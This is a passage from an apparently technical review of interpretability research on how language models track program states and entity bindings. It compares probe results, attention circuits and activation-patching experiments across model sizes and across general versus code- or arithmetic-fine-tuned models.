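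A limit of 256 deleted directions is a third of Pythia 160M's width, but only 7% of Qwen2.5 7B's. Under the same limit, the larger model would probably keep more of the information, so it could appear to depend on it less than the smaller model does. A fair comparison would delete directions from each model until new probes do equally badly on both, then compare the models' answers.

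## Probes on running programs in code-specialised and general models

Programs have an advantage over stories as material for probes because researchers can run them to get the exact state after every line. Researchers can also change what an instruction means and run the same text again to get a different set of correct states, which makes a good test of whether a probe did the tracking itself.

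### A robot in a grid

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, applied this test to a small model trained only on programs. The programs control a robot in an eight-by-eight grid. The robot can move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up, and the programs have no loops or conditions. Each of the 500,000 training texts shows five pairs of grids, followed by a program of 6 to 10 instructions that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The model is a transformer with 350 million parameters, trained by next-token prediction. After training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

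The training texts never show the grid partway through a program, whereas Meta's CWM learned from execution traces that include intermediate states. Jin and Rinard tested whether probes could recover these unseen grid states from the model's hidden states as it wrote each instruction. They averaged the hidden states over all layers and trained probes to predict three facts about the robot after that instruction: its position relative to the start, the direction it faced, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

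A probe could score well even if the hidden states contained only the starting grids and a list of the instructions so far, because the probe might learn to execute the list itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the instructions new meanings, re-executed the programs and trained new probes to predict the new states from the same hidden states. If the model stored only a list, probes should learn the new meanings about as easily as the real ones.

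| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | Meanings scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Without obstacles, swapping left and right just mirrors the robot's path, so a probe could read the true state and reflect it. The drop should therefore be small even if the model does track the robot. Scrambling is a more demanding test because "turn right" now moves the robot forward and "move" turns it left.

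The scrambled comparison isn't perfectly even, because four of the five scrambled instructions turn the robot, compared with two of the real ones. Its direction may therefore be harder to predict whatever the hidden states contain. But a fixed difference in difficulty wouldn't easily explain why the linear probe's drop grew along with the model's accuracy over the second half of training. Jin and Rinard found no significant relationship of this kind for the two-layer network on scrambled meanings. The most likely explanation is that the model stores part of the robot's state, and that the more flexible probes also do a fair amount of the interpreting.

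The control also showed that high probe scores in the first half of training were misleading. The model's programs were very repetitive then, and at one point it answered every request with nine "pick up" instructions. Probes could score well because there was so little to learn. They did better on the real meanings than on the swapped ones only later, once the model wrote more varied programs.

This is decent evidence that a model can learn something about program states from programs and their inputs and outputs. But it comes from one model of one size, trained on a toy language, and the probes don't show whether the model uses the information they detect.

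### Whether a variable can be empty

dmodel, a group that applies interpretability to formal methods, studied a simpler property across models of various sizes and checkpoints. A variable is *nullable* if it may hold no value, which Python writes as None. Suppose a program looks up a name that might be missing from a list. The result is nullable, and code that treats it as an ordinary value can crash. Inside a branch that begins "if x is not None", the same variable is safe to use.

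Nullability describes what a variable could hold in any run of the program, so it is less specific than the world state in one run. A model still has to follow it through the text, because a later check or assignment can change it.

dmodel tested how well models completed 15 programs that use nullable values. It also trained a probe to read, at each use of a variable, whether the model represents the variable as nullable. Models first learned to handle nullable values locally, satisfying many of the Python type checker's requirements, and only later learned how nullability flows across a program. The internal concept developed as models got larger and trained for longer.

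The result for longer training is easier to interpret than the result for size, because two checkpoints of one model have hidden states of the same width. Fifteen programs are also too few to show much about how quickly the ability grows with size.

### When an answer becomes readable, and when the model can use it

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing to Resolution*, compared both sizes and matched pairs on the same programs. One of their examples has this loop at its core:

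```
a, b = 3, 4
for i in range(4):
    a, b = b, a + 1
result = a
```

Each pass copies the old b into a, and puts the old a plus one into b.

| After pass | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| start | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |

The program returns 5. The prompt ends partway through a comment that states the value of the result, just after an opening quotation mark, so the next token should be 5. Chen and colleagues took the hidden state at the prompt's final token after every layer and asked two questions about it.

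The first question concerns *availability*, or whether a linear probe can read the answer from the hidden state h(ℓ) after layer ℓ. The probe produces probabilities P(ℓ) for eleven classes (the ten digits and "other"). The researchers trained it on the "other" class by adding programs whose answers had more than one digit.

The second concerns *readiness*: can the model's own remaining layers produce the answer once the code is gone? The researchers ran the model again on the closing comment alone, replaced the final token's hidden state after layer ℓ with h(ℓ), and let the later layers finish. These layers could attend to the comment but not to the program. The comment alone makes some digits much more likely than others, especially 1, so the researchers subtracted the scores it produces without any replacement:

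D(ℓ) = softmax(z(comment with h(ℓ)) − z(comment alone))

where z stands for the model's scores for the next token. They call this context-stripped decoding.

Two landmark layers follow from these definitions:

first readable layer = the lowest ℓ at which P(ℓ) ranks the right answer first

first ready layer = the lowest ℓ at which P(ℓ) and D(ℓ) both rank the right answer first

Suppose the probe first picks 5 for the loop program at layer 4, and the remaining layers first agree at layer 14. Chen and colleagues call the interval between these layers "brewing", and here it would be ten layers long. Only the length of the interval is a discovery, because the ready layer by definition can't come before the readable one.

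Moving a hidden state into a different prompt is quite artificial, and the later layers might fail for that reason alone. To check, the researchers left the program in place and blocked attention from the comment to the code after a given layer. Accuracy rose and fell across the layers in almost the same way as before, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two experiments. So the results don't seem to depend much on moving the hidden state.

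### A gap of about ten layers

The programs come in six families: passing a value along unchanged (value tracking), arithmetic, conditionals, function calls, loops, and the same loops written out line by line. Each family has 27 difficulty settings with 150 programs each, for a total of 24,300 programs. Chen and colleagues tested 16 models on them, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Coder, Qwen3, DeepSeek-Coder, Code Llama and Llama 2 series. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps.

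The programs are only a few lines long, and every answer is a single digit so that it is one token in every model. The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 200 programs with two-digit answers. The tens digit again became readable before it was ready, but errors in the tens digit disturbed the ones digit. The single-digit measurements may therefore not apply to longer answers.

In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, the answer became readable on average 14% of the way through the model and ready 50% of the way through. The average gap was 10.7 layers, or 38% of the depth. This differs slightly from 50 minus 14 because the average gap excludes programs whose answer never became ready. Across the 16 models, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of the depth.

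The average gap excludes programs that never became ready, which can make the gap look small for hard tasks. Only 61.8% of the arithmetic programs became ready, compared with 84.7% of the value-tracking ones, so the arithmetic average comes from the easier programs. This may explain why the gap was smaller for arithmetic (9.2 layers) than for value tracking (13.7 layers), which is surprising if the gap measures work.

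An answer that is correct by chance at a single layer also counts as success. When the test required correct answers at three consecutive layers, about a quarter of the programs that had counted as ready no longer did, but the average gap stayed at around ten layers.

### Readable does not mean computed

Chen and colleagues say that the answer is already present once a probe can read it, and that the gap is the time the model needs to convert the answer into a usable form. The second claim is more convincing than the first. On loops, the probe first succeeded about 10% of the way through Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, around layer 3, and it would be surprising if the model had finished several passes of a loop by then.

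A linear probe can do some arithmetic itself. Suppose the hidden state holds one number s along one direction and another number n along a second direction. Their sum y = s + n is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. The probe can then give each digit k the score

2ky − k²

which is highest for the digit closest to y. This has exactly the form of a linear probe, so it can output s + n even if the model never added them. In the loop above, four passes always return the starting value of a plus 2. A probe could read the 3 from a copy of the program's first line, recognise a four-pass loop and answer 5.

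The results for harder programs also suggest that the answer often becomes readable before the computation is finished. With one, two and three nested function calls, the answer first became readable at 19%, 16% and 19% of the depth. For arithmetic, it became readable slightly earlier with four steps (17%) than with two (19%). If a model worked through the steps one layer at a time, the answers to longer computations should have become readable later.

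Informed guesses by the probe seem to explain many of these early successes better than the possibility that the model combines all the steps at once. With three nested calls, the probe found the answer at some layer for 91% of programs, but only 2.5% of programs both reached a ready layer and ended in the right answer.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* tested probes on the final values of variables in real Python programs, focusing on cases where the model had answered wrongly. On four code models, the probes did much better than picking a value from the whole vocabulary, but none clearly beat picking at random from the values already in the prompt, scoring 0.9 to 1.2 times that baseline. On another set of Python programs, probes could read the given input at 13 to 16 times chance, but the computed output at only 3 to 5 times chance.

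The same paper reports a more encouraging result for programs whose answer didn't appear in the prompt. In all six models tested, a probe could often recover the right value of a tracked variable when the model got it wrong. However, the probe never did better than the model's own scores for the possible answers. So probes can recover computed values, but they need to be compared with a baseline that accounts for the numbers in the program's text.

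Jin and Rinard's control would help here too. Researchers could re-execute the loop with "a − 1" in place of "a + 1" and train new probes to predict the new answers from the original hidden states. If the new early probes were as accurate as the original ones, the probes would probably be doing the arithmetic themselves. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the model had started the real computation.

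Chen and colleagues probed only for the final digit at the final token, and even a perfect probe for that digit wouldn't show how the model computed it. They didn't test whether (4,4) or (4,5) was readable while the model processed the loop, so their results can't distinguish a model that updates a and b on each pass from one that works out the answer when it reaches the comment that prompts for it.

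### Answers that appear and disappear

Chen and colleagues sort the programs into four outcomes. These are the shares for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, without the 2.7% of programs for which the probe never found the answer:

| Outcome | Ready layer? | What happens next | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | yes | the model gives the right answer | 41.5% |
| Overprocessed | yes | the model gives a wrong answer | 26.4% |
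| Misresolved | no | the late layers settle on one wrong digit | 8.5% |
| Unresolved | no | the late layers don't settle on any digit | 23.7% |

The model also answered correctly in 1,460 cases without ever reaching a ready layer. Including these, it answered about 46% of all 24,300 programs correctly.

Arithmetic has the largest share of overprocessed programs, at 35.6%, while function calls have the largest share of unresolved ones, at 39.6%. A wrong answer in arithmetic usually means that the model had the right digit at some layer and then lost it, while a wrong answer on a function call usually means that it never reached the right digit. Accuracy scores alone would not show this difference.

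The name "overprocessed" implies that later layers ruined a correct answer. To test this, the researchers took the hidden state from the first ready layer and mixed it into a layer shortly afterwards:

h′ = 0.7 h(later) + 0.3 h(ready)

Mixing the ready state in two layers later corrected an average of 47.8% of the overprocessed programs tested, ranging from 36.7% for function calls to 67.3% for value tracking. This shows that the ready state contains information that can change the answer. It is weaker evidence that the model had reached the right answer and then lost it, because the researchers used the right answer to choose which layer to copy. A state chosen because it points to 5 will tend to push the output towards 5. The mixing also made some correct answers wrong, and only 60% of resolved arithmetic programs stayed correct.

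In weaker models, many ready layers are probably due to chance. On arithmetic and function calls, context-stripped decoding on Llama 2 7B was right for at most about a fifth of programs at any one layer, but half of the arithmetic programs counted as having reached a ready layer. For most of these, the right digit must have appeared at a layer other than the most accurate one, which can easily happen by chance with 32 layers and only ten digits. Llama 2's high share of overprocessed arithmetic programs, 41.7%, is therefore weak evidence that the model computed answers and then lost them.

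For unresolved programs, the researchers copied the hidden state from the first readable layer into a layer near the end, using the same mixture. This corrected 22% to 38% of them, depending on the family, and left at least 84% of resolved programs correct. So some of these early states help the model answer, but carrying an early state forward doesn't fix most of the failures.

### From 0.5 to 14 billion parameters

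The Qwen2.5-Coder family shows what changes with size. Each layer number in this table is the average relative depth multiplied by the model's number of layers.

| Size | Layers | First readable | Gap | Resolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 21% (layer 5.1) | 29% (6.9 layers) | 18.0% | 45.1% |
| 1.5B | 28 | 19% (layer 5.4) | 39% (10.9 layers) | 25.2% | 46.1% |
| 3B | 36 | 17% (layer 6.2) | 37% (13.3 layers) | 35.7% | 26.9% |
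| 7B | 28 | 14% (layer 3.9) | 38% (10.7 layers) | 41.2% | 23.8% |
| 14B | 48 | 12% (layer 5.8) | 34% (16.5 layers) | 50.3% | 14.0% |

(The figures for 7B differ slightly from those above because they are averages of the six families' percentages.)

As size increases, more programs resolve and answers become readable at an earlier relative depth. Chen and colleagues conclude that scaling sharpens an existing process without creating a new one. That fits the outcomes well, but the earlier relative depth partly comes from dividing by more layers. Answers became readable at around layer 5 in the 0.5B model and around layer 6 in the 14B model, which has twice as many layers. The layer number for these early readings is roughly fixed, which might be because they depend on the model gathering digits from the program before doing much with them.

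The 1.5B and 7B models allow a cleaner comparison because both have 28 layers. Answers became readable about one and a half layers earlier in the 7B model, but its hidden states are more than twice as wide, which may have helped its probes. The gap was almost the same in both models, at 10.9 and 10.7 layers, although the 7B model has nearly five times as many parameters.

The gap is longer in the models with more layers, which suggests that the number of layers affects it more than the number of parameters. The pattern is tentative, with only five models. A dependence on layers would also explain why the gap looks fairly constant as a percentage, though the 0.5B model, at 29%, fits less well.

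Size made the least difference on value-tracking programs, which required no computation. The 0.5B model resolved 62.8% of them and the 14B model 77.3%. Between the same two models, the share resolved rose from 7.5% to 48.7% on function calls and from 16.8% to 74.0% on conditionals. This difference between program types resembles the split in the boxes task between copying an initial state and working out a changed one. The share of resolved loops, however, fell from 35.5% at 7B to 26.4% at 14B.

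### Code models and their general counterparts

Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B have the same number of layers and the same width, so comparing their probes avoids most of the problems of comparing across sizes. The next table gives the share of programs that reached a ready layer (resolved plus overprocessed) and the share that resolved.

| Family | Ready: general | Ready: Coder | Resolved: general | Resolved: Coder |
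|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value tracking | 92.1 | 84.6 | 80.6 | 70.8 |
| Arithmetic | 53.6 | 61.8 | 21.5 | 26.2 |
| Conditionals | 83.8 | 81.9 | 56.5 | 59.2 |
| Function calls | 53.5 | 56.6 | 19.3 | 27.7 |
| Loops | 62.8 | 66.6 | 17.9 | 35.5 |
| Unrolled loops | 62.4 | 54.7 | 21.3 | 28.0 |
| Average | 68.0 | 67.7 | 36.2 | 41.2 |

The Coder model resolved more programs in five of the six families, with the largest gains on loops and function calls. It did almost ten points worse on value tracking, so the extra training did not improve its ability to carry an unchanged value through a program.

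On average, both models reached a ready layer equally often, so the Coder model's advantage came from keeping the right answer once it was ready. The contrast is clearest on loops, where the Coder model kept the right answer in 53% of the programs that became ready, compared with 29% for the general model. The caveat about lucky hits applies here too, because if the general model had more of them, it would seem to lose more correct answers than it really did.

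The timing was very similar in the two models. Answers became readable at around layer 4 in both, and the average gap was 10.7 layers in the Coder model and 11.6 in the general one. Chen and colleagues also compared the layers at which answers became ready in each of the six families. The two models' averages had a correlation of 0.90, and answers became ready 0.67 layers earlier on average in the Coder model. Six families is a small sample, but these results don't suggest that specialisation reorganised the computation into different stages.

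Some of the gain may come from reading code better rather than from better tracking. Loops and unrolled loops involve the same updates, yet the Coder model's advantage was 17.6 points on loops and 6.7 on unrolled loops. The general model did slightly better when the loop was written out, while the Coder model did better with the loop syntax. This evidence is only suggestive, because Qwen2.5-Coder-14B resolved more unrolled loops than ordinary ones.

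The researchers examined the Coder 7B model's preference for loop syntax in 107 matched pairs of looped and unrolled programs, each with two variables like the example above. The model gave the right digit similar scores in both versions up to layer 21, then higher scores in the loop version. Copying the output of the feed-forward networks in layers 25 and 26 from the loop version into the unrolled one closed 82.6% of the difference in the right digit's score, but corrected only 18.6% of the wrong answers. Loop syntax therefore seems to help more in the late layers, where the answer is strengthened, than in the early ones.

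The improvement was also modest in the other matched pair. Code Llama 7B resolved 24.1% of programs and Llama 2 7B resolved 21.6%, with most of the gain on conditionals. Kim and colleagues had also found little difference between these two models on the boxes task. Code Llama reached a ready layer on fewer programs than Llama 2 (46% compared with 62%), which is another sign that many of Llama 2's ready layers were due to luck.

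DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, which has the same architecture as these two, resolved 38.4%, close to the 7B Qwen models. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the quality of the code data matters more than the architecture. The result does show that the architecture didn't hold Code Llama back, but the models also differ in the amount of training data and in many other aspects of their training.

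The researchers also tested the models on 200 problems from CruxEval-O, in which a model must predict the output of more varied Python functions. The Llama pair differed far more here, with Code Llama scoring 36.5% and Llama 2 scoring 17.5%, while the Qwen pair was almost level at 50.5% and 49.0%. The small Qwen gap is consistent with the general Qwen2.5 models already having much of the benefit of code training.

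At 0.5B, the Coder model scored 1.0%, compared with 7.0% for the general one. On the full set of 800 problems, it copied the question marks that stood in for the answer 98.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues argue that it had more ability than its score reflected, because it was right 40% of the time when it wrote an actual value. But that is only four of about ten answers, so the evidence is weak.

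The evidence suggests that specialisation changes how often the computation succeeds more than it changes the order or timing of its stages. "Stages" is a loose term here, because two models could have gaps of the same length and do different things during them.

The late layers show signs of such differences. Chen and colleagues looked for the layer where a wrong digit overtook the right one in overprocessed programs. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, they could locate it in 82 cases, and in 65 of those it was one of the last six layers. Attention contributed more to the error than the feed-forward network in 67% of cases in the general Qwen2.5 models, 51% in the Coder models, 25% in DeepSeek-Coder and 12.5% in the two Llama models. These exact shares are uncertain because the method reliably reproduced the answers of only 12 of the 16 models.

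In the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B cases where attention seemed to be responsible for the error, removing the part of attention's output that favoured the wrong digit corrected 17% to 19%, while removing a random direction corrected none. So attention contributes to some of these errors, but most have other causes or several causes at once. The difference between the general and Coder models is a hint that code training may change how computation is divided between components, even when the timing barely changes.

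## Attention circuits in general models and their fine-tuned versions

Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder reach their answers at nearly the same layers, but they could be using different components. To check this, researchers have to find the attention heads each model relies on and compare them. They have mostly done so with texts in which nothing changes, such as a list of objects in boxes followed by a question about one box. These experiments show how a model finds a binding when it needs it, but they can't distinguish incremental tracking from query-time retrieval because the current state is the same as the initial one.

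### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model has to name the city where one of them lives. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model marks each pair with an abstract label, a *binding identifier*, which it adds to the hidden states of both members:

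person in pair k: f(person) + b(k)
country in pair k: g(country) + c(k)

Here f and g represent the words themselves, while the vectors b(k) and c(k) indicate only which pair each word belongs to. When the question mentions Alice, the model looks up the country with the matching identifier.

If this is right, swapping the identifiers should swap the answers. The researchers couldn't observe the identifiers directly, but they estimated the difference between the first and the second by averaging hidden states over 500 texts, which cancelled out the effects of particular names and countries. They then added this difference to one pair's hidden states and subtracted it from the other's. The table shows how often Llama 30B still gave the answer that the text supports.

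| Identifiers exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 100% |
| the countries' | 0% | 3% |
| the people's | 0% | 1% |
| both | 97% | 99% |
| both, but with random vectors of the same length | 97% | 100% |

Swapping both sets restores the correct answers because the pairs match again. The identifiers also work across tasks. With three pairs, adding identifiers estimated from sentences about favourite fruits gave 80% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the task's own identifiers and 30% with none added.

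To study size, Feng and Steinhardt repeated the exchange with three pairs on Pythia models and on Llama models up to 30B. The exchange worked better in larger models, and only the larger ones clearly showed binding identifiers. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that representations become more structured with scale. But the task also requires knowing capital cities, and a small model that often answers wrongly has few right answers for the intervention to redirect. Some of the trend could therefore reflect better performance instead of a different way of binding. Feng and Steinhardt left the 65B model out of this comparison because of the compute required, but found the same mechanism in it on a harder task with an extra reasoning step.

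Multiple-choice questions that listed the options first were an exception. On these, an instruction-tuned model called Tulu 13B stored each option's letter together with its text and used no separate identifier. Llama 30B couldn't do this task, so the exception could come from the task or from the instruction tuning.

### Four groups of heads

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced the attention heads that retrieve a binding in Llama 7B. Each prompt listed the contents of seven boxes labelled with random letters, with no operations that changed them. Each clause named the object first ("the apple is in Box F"), but the question ended with "Box F contains the", so the model couldn't find the same phrase earlier and copy what followed. Llama 7B was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven objects.

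The researchers used *path patching*, which replaces the signal along a single connection, such as from one head to the final output, with the signal from a run on a different list. If the probability of the right answer drops, the connection matters. They started with the heads that affect the output directly, then looked for the heads that feed those, and so on. After removing heads that contributed little, they had a circuit of 72 heads, counting a head once for each kind of token at which it works. Llama 7B has 1,024 heads.

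| Group | Heads | Where it works | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure Readers | 5 | the box's letter in the list | information about that clause, to the Position Detectors |
| Position Detectors | 20 | the box's letter in the question | the position of the right clause, to the Position Transmitters |
| Position Transmitters | 7 | the final "the" | the same position, to the Value Fetchers |
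| Value Fetchers | 40 | the final "the" | the object itself, to the output |

Suppose the apple in Box F is the third item on the list. When "F" appears again in the question, the Position Detectors use its earlier mention to get something like "third". The Position Transmitters carry this position to the final token, where the Value Fetchers use it to attend to the third object and copy "apple".

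To find out what each group of heads carries, the researchers patched heads between runs on two lists that had no objects or letters in common. The question was about the third box in the first run and the first box in the second. When they copied the Position Detectors or Transmitters from the first run into the second, the model tended to answer with the third object on the second list. The patch must have supplied a position, because that object's name wasn't on the first list. The position seems to be a count of clauses rather than words, since unrelated text at the start of the list made little difference but an extra clause about another box weakened the effect.

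The Structure Readers' role is less certain. They didn't respond to any of the tests for object, letter or position, and the researchers named them after what they attend to.

### The same heads after fine-tuning

Prakash and colleagues then looked for this circuit in three fine-tuned versions of Llama 7B, none of which specialised in code. Vicuna was fine-tuned on conversations with users. Goat and FLoat were fine-tuned on the same synthetic arithmetic problems, but FLoat's training changed all the parameters, while Goat's used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters.

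The researchers kept the 72 heads they had found in Llama and replaced the output of each of the other heads with its average. *Faithfulness* is this circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

| Model | Full model | Llama's circuit only | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna 7B | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat 7B | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat 7B | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

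Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. The old circuit scored higher in the arithmetic models than in Llama, so the shared heads account for 6 or 7 points of the 16-point gain, and the rest must involve other heads.

A new search in Goat and FLoat produced circuits of 175 heads each, with the same four groups and roles. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning adds components to the circuit. The circuits' sizes are poor evidence for this, because the searches in the tuned models started from 200 heads and the search in Llama started from 90.

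Another of their results suggests that many of the additional heads were already useful before fine-tuning. When they silenced every head in the original Llama except those in Goat's circuit, its accuracy rose from 66% to 77%, most of the way to Goat's 82%. The researchers suspect that some of the silenced heads normally work against the right answer. If so, fine-tuning may improve accuracy partly by reducing this interference. Keeping only the heads in FLoat's circuit raised Llama's accuracy to just 69%, though, so the size of the effect depends on which heads remain.

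Each of the two larger circuits contains 54 of the 72 heads in Llama's original circuit. For the Value Fetchers, the overlap is 27 out of 40, far more than the roughly 3 expected by chance. Still, a quarter of the original heads are missing from each, so Prakash and colleagues are generous in calling the larger circuits approximately a superset of the original.

### Patching activations from one model into another

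The researchers introduced *cross-model activation patching* to locate the improvement. They ran Llama and Goat on the same text and replaced the output of one group of heads in Llama with the output of the corresponding heads in Goat. They then repeated this with FLoat in place of Goat.

Patching the Value Fetchers raised Llama's accuracy to that of the tuned models, and patching the Position Transmitters also raised it substantially. These gains are notable because fine-tuning could have changed how the heads encode information so much that Llama's later layers couldn't use it.

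Prakash and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to better fetching of the object, helped by better information about its position. The Value Fetcher result is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because these heads come at the end of the chain. Their output already contains the object that Goat has found, so copying it into Llama carries over the benefit of every earlier improvement as well as any improvement in fetching. The Position Transmitter result is more informative. Llama's own Value Fetchers still have to find the object in that case, so at least some of the improvement must come before the final step.

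A cleaner test of the Value Fetchers would transfer only the attention patterns of Goat's heads to Llama and use Llama's own heads to extract the object. If this closed the whole gap between the models, better attention would explain Goat's gain. A partial improvement would mean that the way Goat's heads copy the object also matters.

### What "the same mechanism, enhanced" means

Four related 7B models look up the contents of an unchanged box in much the same way. They rely on many of the same attention heads, which pass on the same kinds of information in each model. The arithmetic models do the lookup more reliably.

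This doesn't show that fine-tuning improves state tracking in the same way, because the task involved no changes of state. Kim and colleagues found that on the full boxes task, FLoat's arithmetic training barely helped with boxes whose contents had changed. The training therefore seems to have improved how the model looks up a stored binding, but did little to help it work out a new state.

The results also don't show what training on code does. Gains like Code Llama 13B's on changed boxes are the most important ones for a study of specialisation to explain. That model's extra training was far longer than fine-tuning on arithmetic, so it could change a circuit more.

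### Lookbacks in larger models

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process in more detail. In one of its stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, and the right answer is "unknown" if that person didn't see it being filled.

In a *lookback*, the model copies one piece of information to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token serves as an address for other information stored there that may be needed later, and the copy at the later token serves as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the stored information to the later token.

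What the model copies here is an ordering identifier, which says whether a person, container or drink was the first or second of its kind. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, had studied such identifiers in lists of boxes. For Bob's bottle, the model needs two lookbacks:

1. The hidden state at "beer" has the address "first person, first container". The question creates a matching pointer, which retrieves "first drink".
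2. "First drink" then serves as the pointer, and retrieves the word "beer".

Suppose the right answer to one story is "coffee", its second drink, and the right answer to another is "tea", its first drink. If this account is right, copying the pointer from the tea story into the coffee story should make the model answer "beer", the coffee story's first drink, which is wrong for both stories. Llama 3 70B did this consistently when researchers copied the final token's hidden state at any layer from 34 to 52. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because by then the hidden state contained the word itself.

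Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 405B, a 29-fold range in size. All three models were instruction-tuned, and were chosen because they scored above 80% both on stories like this one and on stories that state who can see whom. Most of the smaller models failed, and the interventions used only stories that the model had answered correctly. So the result shows that large models that succeed do so in a similar way, but it doesn't explain the failures of smaller ones.

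The researchers missed a good chance to compare model sizes at nearly equal accuracy. On the stories without statements about who can see whom, the tuned Qwen2.5 7B scored 95% and the 14B scored 96%. They didn't analyse the 7B model because it did worse on the other stories.

A statement such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" is the nearest thing to an operation in these experiments, because it changes what Bob believes. The model handles it with a third lookback. In Llama 3 70B, patching the statement changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, only patching both changed the answer. The model therefore seems to fetch what it needs from the statement once the question arrives, as in query-time retrieval, though exactly what it fetches remains uncertain.

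A model can also carry out the same steps with different vectors. On a second collection of stories, Llama 3 70B again used pointers to find the answer, but encoded them in very different directions. A probe trained on one collection could therefore fail on the other, even though the model retrieves the answer in the same way.

### Position, name and direct pointer

Order may be enough to find an item in a list of two or three, but it becomes unreliable in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 clauses and found three ways of retrieving an item. They separated them with pairs of texts like this one:

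| | Text the model has to answer | Text that supplies the patch |
|---|---|---|
| First clause | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second clause | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third clause | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth clause | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question about | Tim | Ann |

They copied the final token's hidden state from the second text into the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. Each possible response then indicates what the hidden state contained:

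- "Jam" indicates a *positional* mechanism, because Ann was in the second clause of the other text.
- "Ale" indicates a *lexical* mechanism, which looks for the clause that contains Ann.
- "Pie" indicates a *reflexive* mechanism, which uses a direct pointer to the word "pie".
- "Tea" means that the patch had no effect.

The reflexive mechanism is useful when the question gives the later item in a clause and asks for the earlier one, as in "Who loves tea?" The hidden state at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, which comes later, so a search for "tea" would find no match there. Instead, the model stores a pointer to "Tim" at "tea" and retrieves it from there to answer the question.

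The answer "pie" could also mean that the patch had carried over the finished answer. To rule this out, the researchers changed the other text so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the text the model had to answer. The model didn't respond with "cod" when they patched the usual layer, but it did when they patched the next one. So the earlier hidden state contained a pointer to a word that wasn't in the model's text, and the later one contained the word itself.

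In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, position almost completely determined the answer for clauses at the start and end of a 20-clause list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring clauses. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in a formula for the score of clause i:

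score(i) = w(pos) · N(i; p, σ) + w(lex) · [i = l] + w(ref) · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the clauses indicated by position, name and direct pointer. N is a bell curve centred on p, whose width σ depends on p's place in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive weights also vary with the clause. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 against the model's actual output. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every clause equal probability.

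These results help reconcile the earlier ones. Feng and Steinhardt had found that moving the hidden states to different positions in the text hardly affected binding, while the heads in Llama 7B clearly passed on a position. Both can be true if the identifier means something like "second pair". The model would attach this identifier to the hidden state when it reads the pair, and the identifier would stay attached when researchers move the hidden state.

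They also suggest that the account of the seven-box circuit is incomplete. The test for position in Prakash and colleagues' 2024 experiments used two lists with no objects or letters in common, so a lexical or reflexive pointer from one would have had no target in the other. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed those targets from their own texts, the model relied on position alone. A separate test for box letters could have detected the lexical mechanism, but none could have detected the reflexive one, which is the mechanism to expect when the object comes before the box. Fine-tuning could therefore have changed how much Goat relies on the reflexive mechanism without the tests showing it.

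### Whether the mixture changes with size

Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 at 2B, 9B and 27B, Qwen2.5 at 3B, 7B, 32B and 72B, and Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B. All nine combined the three mechanisms. They relied on position at the start and end of the list, and more on the other two mechanisms in the middle.

In the Qwen family, position had a stronger influence in larger models. The researchers don't report such a trend for Gemma or Llama. Larger Qwen models may represent the order of the clauses more precisely, but the models also differ in depth and width, so the cause is unclear. This is the best evidence here that size changes how a model retrieves a binding, specifically the balance between mechanisms that even the 3B model has.

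The balance between the lexical and positional mechanisms also depends on the text. In Gemma 2 2B, adding more filler sentences between the clauses reduced the lexical mechanism's influence and somewhat increased that of the positional mechanism, although the latter became less precise. Comparisons between model sizes therefore need to use lists of the same length and format.

### Comparing circuits instead of probe scores

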